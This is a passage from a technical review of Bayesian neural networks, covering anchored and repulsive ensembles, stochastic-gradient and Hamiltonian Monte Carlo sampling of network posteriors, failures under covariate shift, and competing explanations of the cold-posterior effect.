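Other researchers have changed the training so that the ensemble targets the posterior. Tim Pearce and colleagues proposed anchored ensembles in 2018. Ordinary weight decay pulls every member's weights towards zero. In an anchored ensemble, the penalty pulls each member's weights towards its own random draw from the prior, w₀.

The one-weight model used above to test dropout shows the effect. With N readings, its exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√(N + 1), or 0.30 for ten readings. The ordinary loss has a single minimum, so all members of a plain ensemble end at the same weight and their spread is zero. An anchored member ends at

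w = (Σₙ yₙ + w₀)/(N + 1)

The average over members is the exact posterior mean, but their standard deviation is 1/(N + 1), or 0.09, instead of the posterior's 0.30. Pearce and colleagues noted that the method tends to underestimate the variance and gave conditions under which the ensemble matches the posterior exactly. In linear models, adding fresh noise of variance 1 to each member's targets also restores the correct standard deviation. Osband and colleagues used this in their 2018 work on exploration. Neither version is exact in general for a nonlinear network.

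In *Repulsive Deep Ensembles Are Bayesian* (2021), Francesco D'Angelo and Vincent Fortuin train all the members together and add a term that pushes each one away from its neighbours. The gradient of the log posterior pulls members towards a peak, and the repulsion grows where they crowd together. The two forces balance when the members are distributed according to the posterior. The proof of this requires an unlimited number of members and a good estimate of their density, but a practical ensemble has perhaps five or ten members in a space of millions of dimensions.

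*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on forecasting El Niño, cites D'Angelo and Fortuin, as well as Wild and colleagues, for the finding that ensembles with these convergence guarantees do not predict better than plain ones. This may be because a deep network's posterior has so many peaks that five random starts are unlikely to reach the same one, which leaves little crowding for repulsion to prevent.

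Adding variation within a peak may be more useful. In a small regression task on aircraft noise, Sommer and Rügamer needed 35 separately trained networks to match one sampling chain of 1,000 draws that began at a trained network. But each network had only three layers of 16 units.

### A larger single network

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, accept that an ensemble beats its own members but question whether disagreement gives it anything a larger network lacks. They measure a prediction's uncertainty as U = 1 − Σ p², summed over the classes, which splits exactly:

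U of the average = variance between members + average U of the members

If two ensemble members assign probabilities of 0.98 and 0.27 to a class, the total uncertainty is 0.47, of which 0.25 is variance between the members and 0.22 is the members' own average uncertainty. Bayesians usually interpret the variance as epistemic uncertainty and expect it to be higher on unfamiliar data.

The variance among the members' predictions was higher on shifted images, but so was the members' own uncertainty. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain on average. The variance was then almost the same for both, across 13 ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In a case where they could compute the exact posterior, the posterior's variance was still higher on unfamiliar data in the same comparison. They conclude that the members are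 not true posterior samples and advise caution in using their disagreement to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

The variance also equals the amount by which averaging improves the Brier score. In the example, if the class is correct, the members' scores average 0.53 and the combined prediction scores 0.28, a difference of 0.25. To test whether a larger network improves the same predictions, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network whose overall score matched the ensemble's. Their per-image improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set, about as high as the correlations between two ensembles with matching performance.

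Finally, they plotted performance on shifted data against performance on ordinary data for many single networks. The ensembles fell on the same trend for accuracy, likelihood, Brier score and a measure of calibration. Ensembles therefore improve performance on shifted data by about as much as their performance on ordinary data would predict.

The finding of Abe and colleagues applies to networks that match the ensemble's score on clean images. The wider networks that Ovadia and colleagues tested did not have to meet that condition, so their failure to gain anything under heavy corruption need not contradict the finding. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that a network that matches the ensemble is not always straightforward to train, and they still recommend ensembling as a dependable way to improve an existing model.

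*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), a benchmark of networks that learn to make predictions from tables of data, gives some support to both sides. With tables of 1,000 rows, an ensemble roughly matched a single network of the next larger size. Ensembles also improved on their average member at every size, including the largest, but the gain from averaging draws within one peak, using the variational optimiser IVON, shrank as the networks grew.

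In the ImageNet comparison by Hofman and colleagues, ensembles detected unfamiliar images better than a single network the size of one ensemble member, so the result doesn't show how a larger single network would compare.

### Cheaper variants

An ensemble of M networks multiplies the cost of training, storage and prediction by M. This is a serious obstacle for large language models, although researchers have built ensembles of the reward models used to train them. Gillis and Trappenberg list several ways of saving computation:

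- Snapshot ensembles save several networks from one training run, raising the learning rate after each to move on to another solution.
- BatchEnsemble gives all members a common weight matrix, which each member rescales with two vectors of its own. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, five members need 1.01 million numbers instead of 5 million.
- MIMO (multi-input multi-output) trains several subnetworks inside one network, which then gives several predictions in a single pass.

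Gillis and Trappenberg also give some single networks top ratings for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These networks measure an input's distance from the training data. Abe and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble, MIMO and Monte Carlo dropout under distribution shift. All three followed the same trend as ordinary single networks, as did ensembles that mixed different architectures.

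## Sampling the posteriors of modern deep networks

A deep ensemble puts one network at each peak it reaches, regardless of the peak's posterior probability. A sampler such as Neal's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, but every leapfrog step needs a gradient over the whole training set. Ordinary training needs only gradients from small random batches. In 2011 Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh turned this kind of training into a sampler, and the methods that followed are called stochastic-gradient MCMC.

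### Gradient descent with matched noise

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, add Gaussian noise to each step of batch training. With N training cases, a batch of n cases and a step size ε, the update (SGLD for short) is

w ← w + (ε/2) [∇ log p(w) + (N/n) Σᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)] + η

where η is a fresh draw from a Gaussian with variance ε. The factor N/n scales the batch up to the size of the full data set. Without η, this is ordinary training with weight decay, which heads for a MAP estimate. The gradient pulls the weights towards a peak and the noise pushes them away. Because the noise variance matches the step size, the two balance when the weights have the spread of the posterior.

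The balance is exact only for infinitely small steps and exact gradients, so SGLD has two sources of error. Estimating the gradient from a batch adds unwanted noise of variance (ε²/4)V, where V is the variance of the gradient estimate. SGLD also omits the accept-or-reject test that would correct for finite steps, because the test needs the whole data set. As ε shrinks, the unwanted noise becomes negligible relative to the injected noise, because its variance falls with ε² rather than ε, and the share of moves that the test would have rejected goes to zero.

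A single weight shows the size of these errors. For a Gaussian posterior with precision λ, the sampler settles at a variance of

(1 + εV/4) / [λ(1 − ελ/4)]

Suppose 100 readings, each with noise variance 1, measure a weight whose prior variance is also 1. Then λ is 101 and the correct standard deviation is 0.100. With batches of ten, V is about 100²/10 = 1,000. At ε = 0.004, batch noise doubles the variance and omitting the test raises it another 11%, giving a standard deviation of 0.148. At ε = 0.0004, the standard deviation is 0.105, but each step closes only 2% of the distance to the peak instead of 20%, so the chain takes about ten times as many steps.

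Welling and Teh let the step size fall towards zero, slowly enough that the step sizes still sum to infinity. The sampler is then exact in the limit, though it moves ever more slowly. They start collecting samples once εV/4 is far below 1, and estimate that crossing the posterior takes on the order of N/n steps, or one pass through the data. They therefore call the method "not a silver bullet". Their experiments used simple models, including a logistic regression on 32,561 cases, and no neural networks. In practice, people commonly keep the step size constant, as *Federated Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2020) notes, so both errors persist.

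In 2014 Tianqi Chen and colleagues added momentum, as in HMC. Friction removes some of the momentum at every step, and injected noise replaces the lost energy. Ruqi Zhang and colleagues developed a cyclical version, which Fort and colleagues compared with ensembles. It shrinks the step size after each jump so that the chain can sample the new region.

### A reference run of 60 million epochs

Good test scores could not show how close any of these samplers came to the true posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) set out to build a reference, however much computation it took. They ran HMC with full gradients and the accept-or-reject test on 512 of Google's TPU processors.

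Their main network was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs. They changed the usual training setup to give the posterior a clear meaning. Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, so they replaced it. They also left out data augmentation, the random shifting and flipping of training images, because it does not correspond to a valid likelihood. Replacing rectified linear units with smooth activations raised the acceptance rate.

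They set the length of each trajectory from the prior. In a Gaussian with standard deviation s, HMC's simulated motion oscillates with period 2πs, and after a quarter period the position depends only on the fresh random momentum. With a prior variance of 1/5, a quarter period is 0.702. At a step size of 0.00001, each sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps, and each step requires a full pass through the data. Three chains each discarded 50 samples and kept 240, so producing the 720 kept samples took about 61 million passes. The single networks in the comparison trained for 500 passes each. One sample took roughly an hour, so a chain of 290 took about 12 days.

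The table below compares the methods on the ordinary test images and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains copies of those images with the 16 corruptions that Ovadia and colleagues used. Agreement is the share of ordinary test images on which a method picks the same class as HMC. For HMC itself, agreement compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images |
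|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| SGLD with momentum | 89.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% |
| SGLD with momentum and cycles | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |

On ordinary images, HMC beat the single network by six percentage points and the ensemble by one. It also had the best likelihood on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of film reviews. The single network had the worst calibration, and the other methods were about equal. These results, all obtained at the ordinary Bayes temperature of 1, contradict the suspicion that a large network's exact posterior predicts badly and that approximations work only because they differ from it.

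HMC's margin over methods that used less computation was small, however. The ensemble used 25,000 passes, about 1/2,400 of HMC's computation, and the cyclical sampler matched HMC's accuracy. The ban on augmentation also lowered the single network's accuracy, since augmentation is a standard way to improve ordinary training. The comparison shows what averaging adds under conditions that suit the Bayesian model but that a practitioner would not use.

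The ensemble's predictions matched HMC's as often as SGLD's did and more often than those of mean-field inference. This extends Wilson and Izmailov's toy regression result to an image network.

The prior mattered less than critics had expected. On the film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. Making the Gaussian wider hardly changed the results. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior makes nearly every sampled network overconfident, but their averaged prediction need not be. For some test images, the chain moved between networks that gave the true class a probability near 1 and networks that gave it a probability near 0.

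### Mixing in predictions and in weights

Samples from a chain that never leaves one region would make a poor reference. Izmailov and colleagues checked for this with R̂, a statistic that compares the variance of all the chains pooled with the variance within each chain. R̂ is close to 1 when the chains cover the same range. If two chains each have a variance of 1 but centre on 0 and 2, the pooled variance is 2 and R̂ is well above 1.

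For the predicted probabilities, R̂ was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. For the weights, most R̂ values were low but some were very large, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space. Some of this difference is harmless because many of the posterior's peaks are equivalent. For a fixed amount of computation, using two or three chains gave only slightly better predictions than using one.

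A single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, yet each chain produced networks with varied predictions. Izmailov and colleagues infer that the posterior contains large connected regions in which the network's predictions vary widely. A Gaussian around one solution would miss most of such a region. As with any MCMC run, there may also be large regions that no chain found.

### Worse than one network on corrupted images

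One reason for wanting a posterior is to recognise unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers used low confidence to tell CIFAR-100 photographs from CIFAR-10 ones, HMC had an AUROC of 0.857 and the ensemble 0.853, nearly the same. With house numbers in place of CIFAR-100, HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. A specialised detector that uses distances between internal features, and no posterior, scored 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on house numbers.

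HMC had the highest accuracy on clean images but the lowest on corrupted ones, slightly below that of a single ordinary network. Under the strongest version of one corruption, which makes images blocky but still recognisable to people, HMC was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%. The cyclical stochastic-gradient sampler came closer to HMC's predictions than plain SGLD did, and was less robust to corruption. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the success of approximate Bayesian methods on corrupted data may be a sign that these methods approximate the posterior poorly.

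### Weights that the training data never test

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights that the training data do not constrain. In the MNIST handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The weights on those pixels are always multiplied by zero, so they don't affect the likelihood, and their posterior distribution is the same as their prior. Each sampled network therefore has random weights on those pixels, which send random signals into the network if noise makes the corners of a test image nonzero. The MAP estimate avoids the problem because weight decay has pushed the same weights to zero.

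Suppose a linear model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ was always 0 in training. The data have fixed w₁ at 1, but w₂ still has its standard Gaussian prior. For a test input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the MAP prediction is 1. The posterior predictive also has a mean of 1, with a standard deviation of 3. Averaging a linear model over its posterior therefore leaves the mean prediction unchanged and correctly adds uncertainty.

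The damage appears when the sum passes through a nonlinear unit. A rectified linear unit outputs max(0, 1 + 3w₂), which averages 1.76 over the prior for w₂, while the MAP network still gives 1. With x₂ = 10, the average is 4.5. A network has many such units, each with its own random weight, and later layers receive patterns that were absent from training.

This can also happen with pixels that vary. If two inputs are always equal, the data determine only the sum of their weights, as in the two-weight example that showed the weakness of mean-field inference. The difference between the weights keeps its prior variance of 2, and it affects the prediction for any test image in which the inputs differ. Mean-field inference wrongly reduces that variance to 0.2, which gives some protection on such images. With Gaussian noise added to MNIST digits, accuracy was 71% for MAP, 63% for mean-field inference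 and 43% for HMC.

Several experiments support the explanation. The training images vary a lot along some directions of the input space and hardly at all along others. Along the low-variance directions, the sampled weights matched the prior almost exactly. Noise in those directions hurt HMC badly but barely affected MAP, whereas noise in the high-variance directions hurt both about equally. For convolutional networks, the same argument applies to small patches of the image instead of single pixels. Shifting a whole image preserves the relations within its patches, and HMC performed well on shifted images.

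Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average networks that are each close to a MAP estimate, and dropout avoids it for a similar reason. The explanation is less complete for SGLD, which was the most robust method in the first study even though it injects noise in every direction, including the unused ones.

By the same argument, sampling should also struggle with very small training sets, which leave many directions untested. With 50 MNIST training digits, HMC was 53% accurate and MAP 66%; with 1,000, both reached 90%. By contrast, Rasmussen found in 1995 that sampling had its clearest advantage on the smallest sets. His tasks had far fewer inputs, and his sampler adjusted the prior variances to the data instead of fixing them in advance.

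### A prior fitted to the inputs

HMC samples from the posterior that Bayes' rule specifies in these experiments, so the fault lies in the prior. An independent Gaussian prior on every weight implies that a corner pixel in an image of a digit, if it ever lit up, would probably matter as much as one in the middle, which hardly anyone believes.

The proposed remedy, EmpCov, gives the first layer's weights a Gaussian prior with covariance cΣ + δI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, c sets the overall scale and δ is a small constant. Weights along directions in which the inputs never vary have a prior variance of only δ. In the example above, a δ of 0.0001 would reduce the standard deviation of the disturbance at x₂ = 3 from 3 to 0.03. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

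EmpCov raised the accuracy of a convolutional network on noisy MNIST digits from 33% to 58%, and on CIFAR-10 it made HMC competitive with deep ensembles. On MNIST, it did little against fog or added brightness, which shift the average value of all pixels. A second prior, which keeps the weights in each filter summing to nearly zero, helped there, but neither prior closes the gap in every case. EmpCov also assumes that directions with more variation should have larger weights, which can be wrong. In a test with added pixels that revealed the class in training but not in testing, a fully connected network was 87% accurate with EmpCov and 91% with the ordinary prior.

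### Chains that start from trained networks

The 2021 run started from random weights and used the full data set at every step. Newer samplers start each chain at a trained network and often use batches. In *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) go through the batches in one order and then in reverse, which cancels much of the batch error. The remaining bias is proportional to the square of the step size, so halving the step cuts the bias to a quarter, compared with a half in ordinary batch sampling.

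Their proof requires a posterior with a single peak, which a network does not have, so they sample a different distribution. They train for 20 passes, average the weights over the last five, and add a penalty that keeps the chain near this average. Sampling takes another 40 passes, twice as many as training. On clothing images, photographs of faces and chest X-rays, combining several such chains gave slightly better accuracy and clearly better calibration than ensembles of the same number of trained networks. R̂ was close to 1, which shows that the chains had covered the restricted distribution around one solution, but that distribution can be far from the full posterior.

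The restriction may also limit the damage from unused weights. Paulin and colleagues set the penalty's width to 0.14. For a weight that the data do not constrain, combining this penalty with the 2021 study's prior variance of 1/5 would reduce the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.13.

Microcanonical samplers also replace the dynamics with those of a particle that moves at constant speed, so the gradient and the noise change only its direction. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) starts one such chain from each member of a deep ensemble and tunes the sampler's settings automatically. This method was up to ten times faster than earlier sampling methods. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) extends it to mini-batches, which larger data sets require.

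In their 2026 paper *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer argue from results like these that sampling is ready to replace other approximations. They report that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the training before it, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. They collected the comparisons below, except the one on a language model.

| Network and data | Weights | Compared with | NLL, comparison | NLL, sampling |
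|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Deep ensemble | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Weight averaging | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Accuracy rose from 90% to 91% in the first case and stayed at 77% in the second, so the gains were mainly in the quality of the probabilities. The third result comes from Paulin and colleagues' sampler, which also cut the calibration error from 0.014 to 0.005. Comparing it with weight averaging is weaker evidence than comparing it with a deep ensemble, because much of the gain could come simply from combining several networks. The first two results come from Sommer's own microcanonical sampler, and outside groups have not yet provided similar comparisons.

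### The cost of prediction and the question of convergence

The main computational burden is now prediction rather than training, because every stored sample has to process each new input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a prediction can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as it would with one network, not counting the time to load the weights. They recommend keeping all samples on disk and then compressing them into a smaller set that gives nearly the same predictions. Methods for this are at an early stage, and the right set may depend on the use, since estimating a rare outcome needs more samples than estimating an average. Stochastic-gradient samplers are also very sensitive to batch size, step size and noise level, and there is little published guidance on choosing them.

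Critics object that nobody can tell whether these chains have reached the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer agree that no realistic amount of computation can guarantee convergence, and that sampling remains an approximation. They defend it as more flexible than a Gaussian approximation, and judge it by its predictions. They justify omitting the accept-or-reject test by arguing that it would reject nearly every move in high dimensions, and that poor starting points and too few samples usually cause larger errors than the finite step size does.

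This defence gives up part of what distinguished sampling. A short chain that begins at a trained network stays near it, so the random starts still determine how much weight each peak receives, as in a plain ensemble. The chain adds the spread around each peak, and the likelihoods above suggest that this spread is worth having. The usual diagnostics can't show how much of the posterior is missing. Sommer and Rügamer consider R̂ uninformative for weights, because of the equivalent peaks, and warn that applying it to predictions can give chains a good score merely because they are similar. A direct comparison with a long HMC run would be more convincing, but the 2021 reference covers only a few small networks, and its chains still differed in the predicted class for 6% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

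## The cold-posterior effect and its explanations, from 2020

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that the posterior did not predict well for two deep networks. They got much better predictions by artificially sharpening it, which should not help if the model is right. They called this the cold-posterior effect, and researchers have since blamed it on data augmentation, the labels, the likelihood, the prior and the sampler.

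### Tempering a posterior

Tempering raises the posterior to the power 1/T and rescales it so that the probabilities sum to one:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the tempered posterior is the Bayes posterior. Lowering T below 1 gives a cold posterior, which is more concentrated around the peaks, and as T approaches zero only the MAP estimate remains. Raising T above 1 gives a warm posterior, which is flatter.

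Suppose a coin gives 8 heads and 2 tails, and every bias seemed equally plausible beforehand. If θ is the probability of heads, the posterior is proportional to θ⁸(1 − θ)², with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. At T = 0.1, the exponents become 80 and 20, the mean rises to 0.79, and the standard deviation falls to 0.04. Observing 80 heads and 20 tails would give the same posterior, so cooling to T = 0.1 is equivalent to counting every toss ten times.

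Some researchers temper only the likelihood:

p(D | w)^(1/T) p(w)

With a flat prior, tempering the likelihood alone gives the same result as tempering the whole posterior. With a prior proportional to θ(1 − θ), which mildly favours a fair coin, tempering the likelihood alone at T = 0.1 gives a mean of 0.79, while tempering the whole posterior gives 0.75 because it also raises the prior to the tenth power. The difference matters less for networks with Gaussian priors. Raising a Gaussian of variance s² to the power 1/T gives another Gaussian, of variance Ts², so anyone who also tunes the prior variance can reach the same posterior either way.

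### The 2020 experiments

The first of the two tasks was to classify CIFAR-10 photographs with a ResNet-20. The second was to judge whether IMDB film reviews were favourable, using a smaller network with convolutional and recurrent layers trained on 20,000 reviews. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1. A stochastic-gradient sampler with momentum and a cyclical step size made 1,500 passes through the photographs, which gave 27 networks to average, and 500 passes through the reviews, which gave 7.

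On CIFAR-10, accuracy and likelihood improved greatly once T fell below 1/10, and the gain persisted down to T = 0.0001, where the 50,000 photographs carry the weight of 500 million. Averaging predictions over the cold posterior beat a single conventionally trained network, which reached 92.2% accuracy, while the Bayes posterior did worse. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also improved the Brier score and the calibration error on both tasks.

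A poor sampler could have caused these results, so Wenzel and colleagues checked theirs. The momenta should have a known distribution at each temperature, and certain averages of the weights multiplied by their gradients should have known values. The sampler's output matched both. They also generated data from the prior of some small networks, so that T = 1 had to be best on average, and compared the sampler with full HMC. The two agreed closely, and both did best at T = 1. On CIFAR-10, a temperature below 1 gave the best results at every batch size from 32 to 256. Finally, they extrapolated to an unlimited number of sampled networks and found that the negative log-likelihood at T = 1 would level off at 0.341, still worse than the cold result.

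They then reviewed earlier papers and found that many had cooled the posterior with little comment. Four papers on sampling had used temperatures of 1/5 or lower, one of them because of a programming mistake. The original code for Ruqi Zhang's cyclical sampler also cooled the posterior by accident, to a temperature of about 0.004. Papers on variational inference had multiplied the divergence from the prior by factors between 1/2 and 0.00001, which is equivalent to tempering the likelihood alone. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

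This troubles Bayesians because, if a network's prior and likelihood describe how the data arose, no prediction has a better expected score than the posterior predictive at T = 1. In the coin example, if every bias is equally common, then among coins that give 8 heads in ten tosses, the next toss is heads 75% of the time. A forecaster who announces the cold answer, 0.79, therefore scores worse on average than one who announces 0.75. When a cold posterior reliably predicts better, either the prior or the likelihood is wrong, or the sampler has not reached the posterior. If the true posterior predicts badly, approximating it more closely is of little use.

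### Data augmentation

The 2021 study that ran HMC on 512 processors got a different result on the film reviews. Of the six temperatures it tried, from 0.03 to 10, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood. Only the calibration error was slightly better at colder temperatures. To find the reason for the disagreement, the study reran the 2020 code on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation, and replaced batch normalisation in some runs.

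| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Per image | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Per image | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Cooling improved results when the data were augmented and worsened them otherwise, regardless of the normalisation used. The best result needed both augmentation and cooling, so giving up augmentation to keep T = 1 lowers accuracy by about four percentage points.

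With data augmentation, each training step uses a randomly altered copy of an image. Over many steps, training therefore uses the average log-probability of the label across the copies, which is not the logarithm of a valid probability. Suppose two copies of a photograph give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and "dog" is the only alternative. Averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.67 for cat and 0.22 for dog, which sum to 0.89 rather than 1. Averaging also counts each of K copies as only 1/K of an observation. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that this softened likelihood makes the network underfit its training data, and that cooling corrects for it.

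Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, reject counting every copy as a full observation because nobody labelled the copies separately. Rotation through every possible angle would also supply infinitely many observations, which would swamp the prior. They instead average the probabilities over the copies and then take the logarithm. In the example this gives 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, which sum to one. With a small fixed set of alterations they could compute this likelihood exactly, and the cold-posterior effect remained, so an invalid likelihood can't be the only reason augmentation produces it. In 2022 Gregor Bachmann, Lorenzo Noci and Thomas Hofmann analysed simplified models in which the copies are correlated but the likelihood treats them as independent. They proved that tempering reduces this error,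 with the temperature reflecting how much information the copies really add.

Augmentation also can't explain the cold-posterior effect on the film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues used none. But that result is disputed. The HMC researchers ran the published code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with about 81% in the original paper.

### Curated labels

In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), Aitchison starts from the way people build image collections. The makers of CIFAR-10 told their labellers that it was worse to include a doubtful image than to leave out a good one. Suppose that S people label each image independently, and it enters the collection only if they all agree. If the network gives one labeller's choosing class y a probability of p, the probability that all S choose it is

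p × p × … × p = p^S

This is the tempered likelihood with T = 1/S. Several unanimous labels favour confident networks much more strongly than a single label does. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the likelihood by 1.1 with one label and by 1.95 with seven.

The correspondence is approximate because a complete model would also include the rejected images. These carry information, since disagreement suggests that an image lies near the boundary between classes. The probability of disagreement is 1 − Σ p^S, summed over the classes, but nobody kept the rejected images. In simulations, the best temperature was roughly 1/S.

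Aitchison tested the theory on Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy. Networks were trained and tested on two sets of galaxies, one chosen at random and one curated to include those on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling cut the loss and the error rate by a factor of about three on the curated set and by about 20% on the random set. A second test used about 50 labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Training on one label per image gave a strong cold-posterior effect, and training on all 50 nearly removed it. Aitchison grants that this is unsurprising, since 50 labels make the likelihood 50 times stronger, much as cooling does, but argues that a Bayesian should use all the labels. In a third test, adding random errors to the labels made the effect disappear and then reverse.

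These results show that cooling exploits reliable labels, but they don't show that curation makes cooling necessary. Random rotation of the galaxy images during training could explain the effect that remained on the uncurated set. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) found in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that, without data augmentation, T = 1 was close to optimal on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, although both datasets were curated. They could produce the effect through artificial curation, using copies of a trained network as labellers, but only when they curated both the training and test sets. This removed the ambiguous images, on which confidence hurts performance, from both sets.

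### A likelihood that overstates label noise

Curation is one reason labels can be more reliable than the model assumes. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue more generally that standard Bayesian networks expect too much noise in the labels. Someone who learns that a handwritten digit is a 7 should be nearly certain that a second person would also call it a 7, but a network's prior may imply much more doubt.

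They showed this with Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, so sampling error can't be the cause. The data were 100 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When the assumed noise level was correct, T = 1 gave the best likelihood. A cold posterior was best when the assumed standard deviation was 1, and a warm one was best when it was 0.01. In this setting, tempering is the same as multiplying both the kernel and the assumed noise variance by T. Cooling therefore corrects overestimated noise but also shrinks the prior over functions. Tempering changes the error bars but not the mean prediction, so the regression example does not explain why cooling raised accuracy on CIFAR-10. They did find that cooling improved both accuracy and likelihood when they classified CIFAR-10 images with a Gaussian process, the infinite-width limit of a network. That posterior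 has no exact formula, so they had to sample it.

In regression, a user can simply lower the noise variance. The usual likelihood for classification has no such setting, and Kapoor and colleagues work out what it implies. Suppose that before seeing a label, every set of probabilities for the C classes is equally plausible. After one label, the mean probability of the observed class is 2/(C + 1). For CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, that is 2/101, so the model would be about 2% confident in a label it has just been shown. Tempering the likelihood changes the formula to

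(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T)

which is 10% at T = 0.1 and about 50% at T = 0.01. A real network's weights have a prior of their own, which does not make all class probabilities equally plausible, so actual confidence can be higher or lower than this.

As an alternative, Kapoor and colleagues replace the usual likelihood with one based on the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities, and include an explicit parameter for label noise. At T = 1, this likelihood matched or beat tempering, even with data augmentation. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes a related remedy, a prior that favours confident class probabilities. With this prior, a ResNet-20 at T = 1 nearly matched the accuracy of a cold posterior on CIFAR-10. But cold posteriors are much easier to sample, and the paper still recommends them as the practical choice for a misspecified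 model.

These repairs change one part of the model and remove most or all of the advantage of cooling, which is good evidence that the assumed label noise matters. They do not explain the cases where cooling helps for other reasons.

### Priors on the weights

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold-posterior effect. When they drew networks from it, each one put nearly all the CIFAR-10 photographs into the same few classes, which a useful classifier would not do. The effect also grew as they made fully connected networks deeper or wider. Changing the variance of the Gaussian prior did not remove it.

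Noci and colleagues, who included two of the 2020 paper's authors, tested the prior's role directly by varying the number of training cases. The log-likelihood is a sum over the training cases, whereas the log-prior is added only once, so the prior has more influence when there are fewer cases, and a bad prior should do more damage. But under the curation theory, the best temperature should not depend on the number of cases. The researchers trained networks on random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 house-number photographs, without augmentation and with the same number of gradient steps each time. The full data set had shown no cold-posterior effect, but the subsets did, and the effect was strongest in the smallest subset.

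They saw the same trend with two overlapping clusters of points, for which the best boundary is a straight line. The network could represent that line, but with 32 points its posterior gave a more complicated boundary at T = 1 than at T = 0.01. This suggests that the Gaussian prior gave too much weight to complicated functions.

Better priors have had mixed success in reducing the cold-posterior effect. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors improved fully connected networks and reduced the effect. For convolutional networks, priors that correlate neighbouring weights improved accuracy, but the effect grew. Kapoor and colleagues add that the effect Fortuin's group reported on photographs of clothing, without augmentation, was only about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy. In the HMC study, prior families had differed little on film reviews. A poor prior therefore seems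 to matter most when data are scarce, and changing its shape does not reliably remove the effect.

### Underfitting

Misspecification alone does not predict that cooling will help. Before 2020, statisticians had mainly studied warm posteriors, which Peter Grünwald and others used to correct misspecified models that overfit. The thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that misspecification leads to a cold-posterior effect only if the Bayes posterior underfits. An overestimate of label noise, a diluted likelihood and an overly strong prior can each keep the posterior from fitting the training data closely enough.

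The thesis also argues that a tempered posterior is the ordinary Bayes posterior of a different model. A tempered likelihood is not a valid one by itself. For two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, raising each to the tenth power gives values that sum to 0.35. One can restore the total to one by writing

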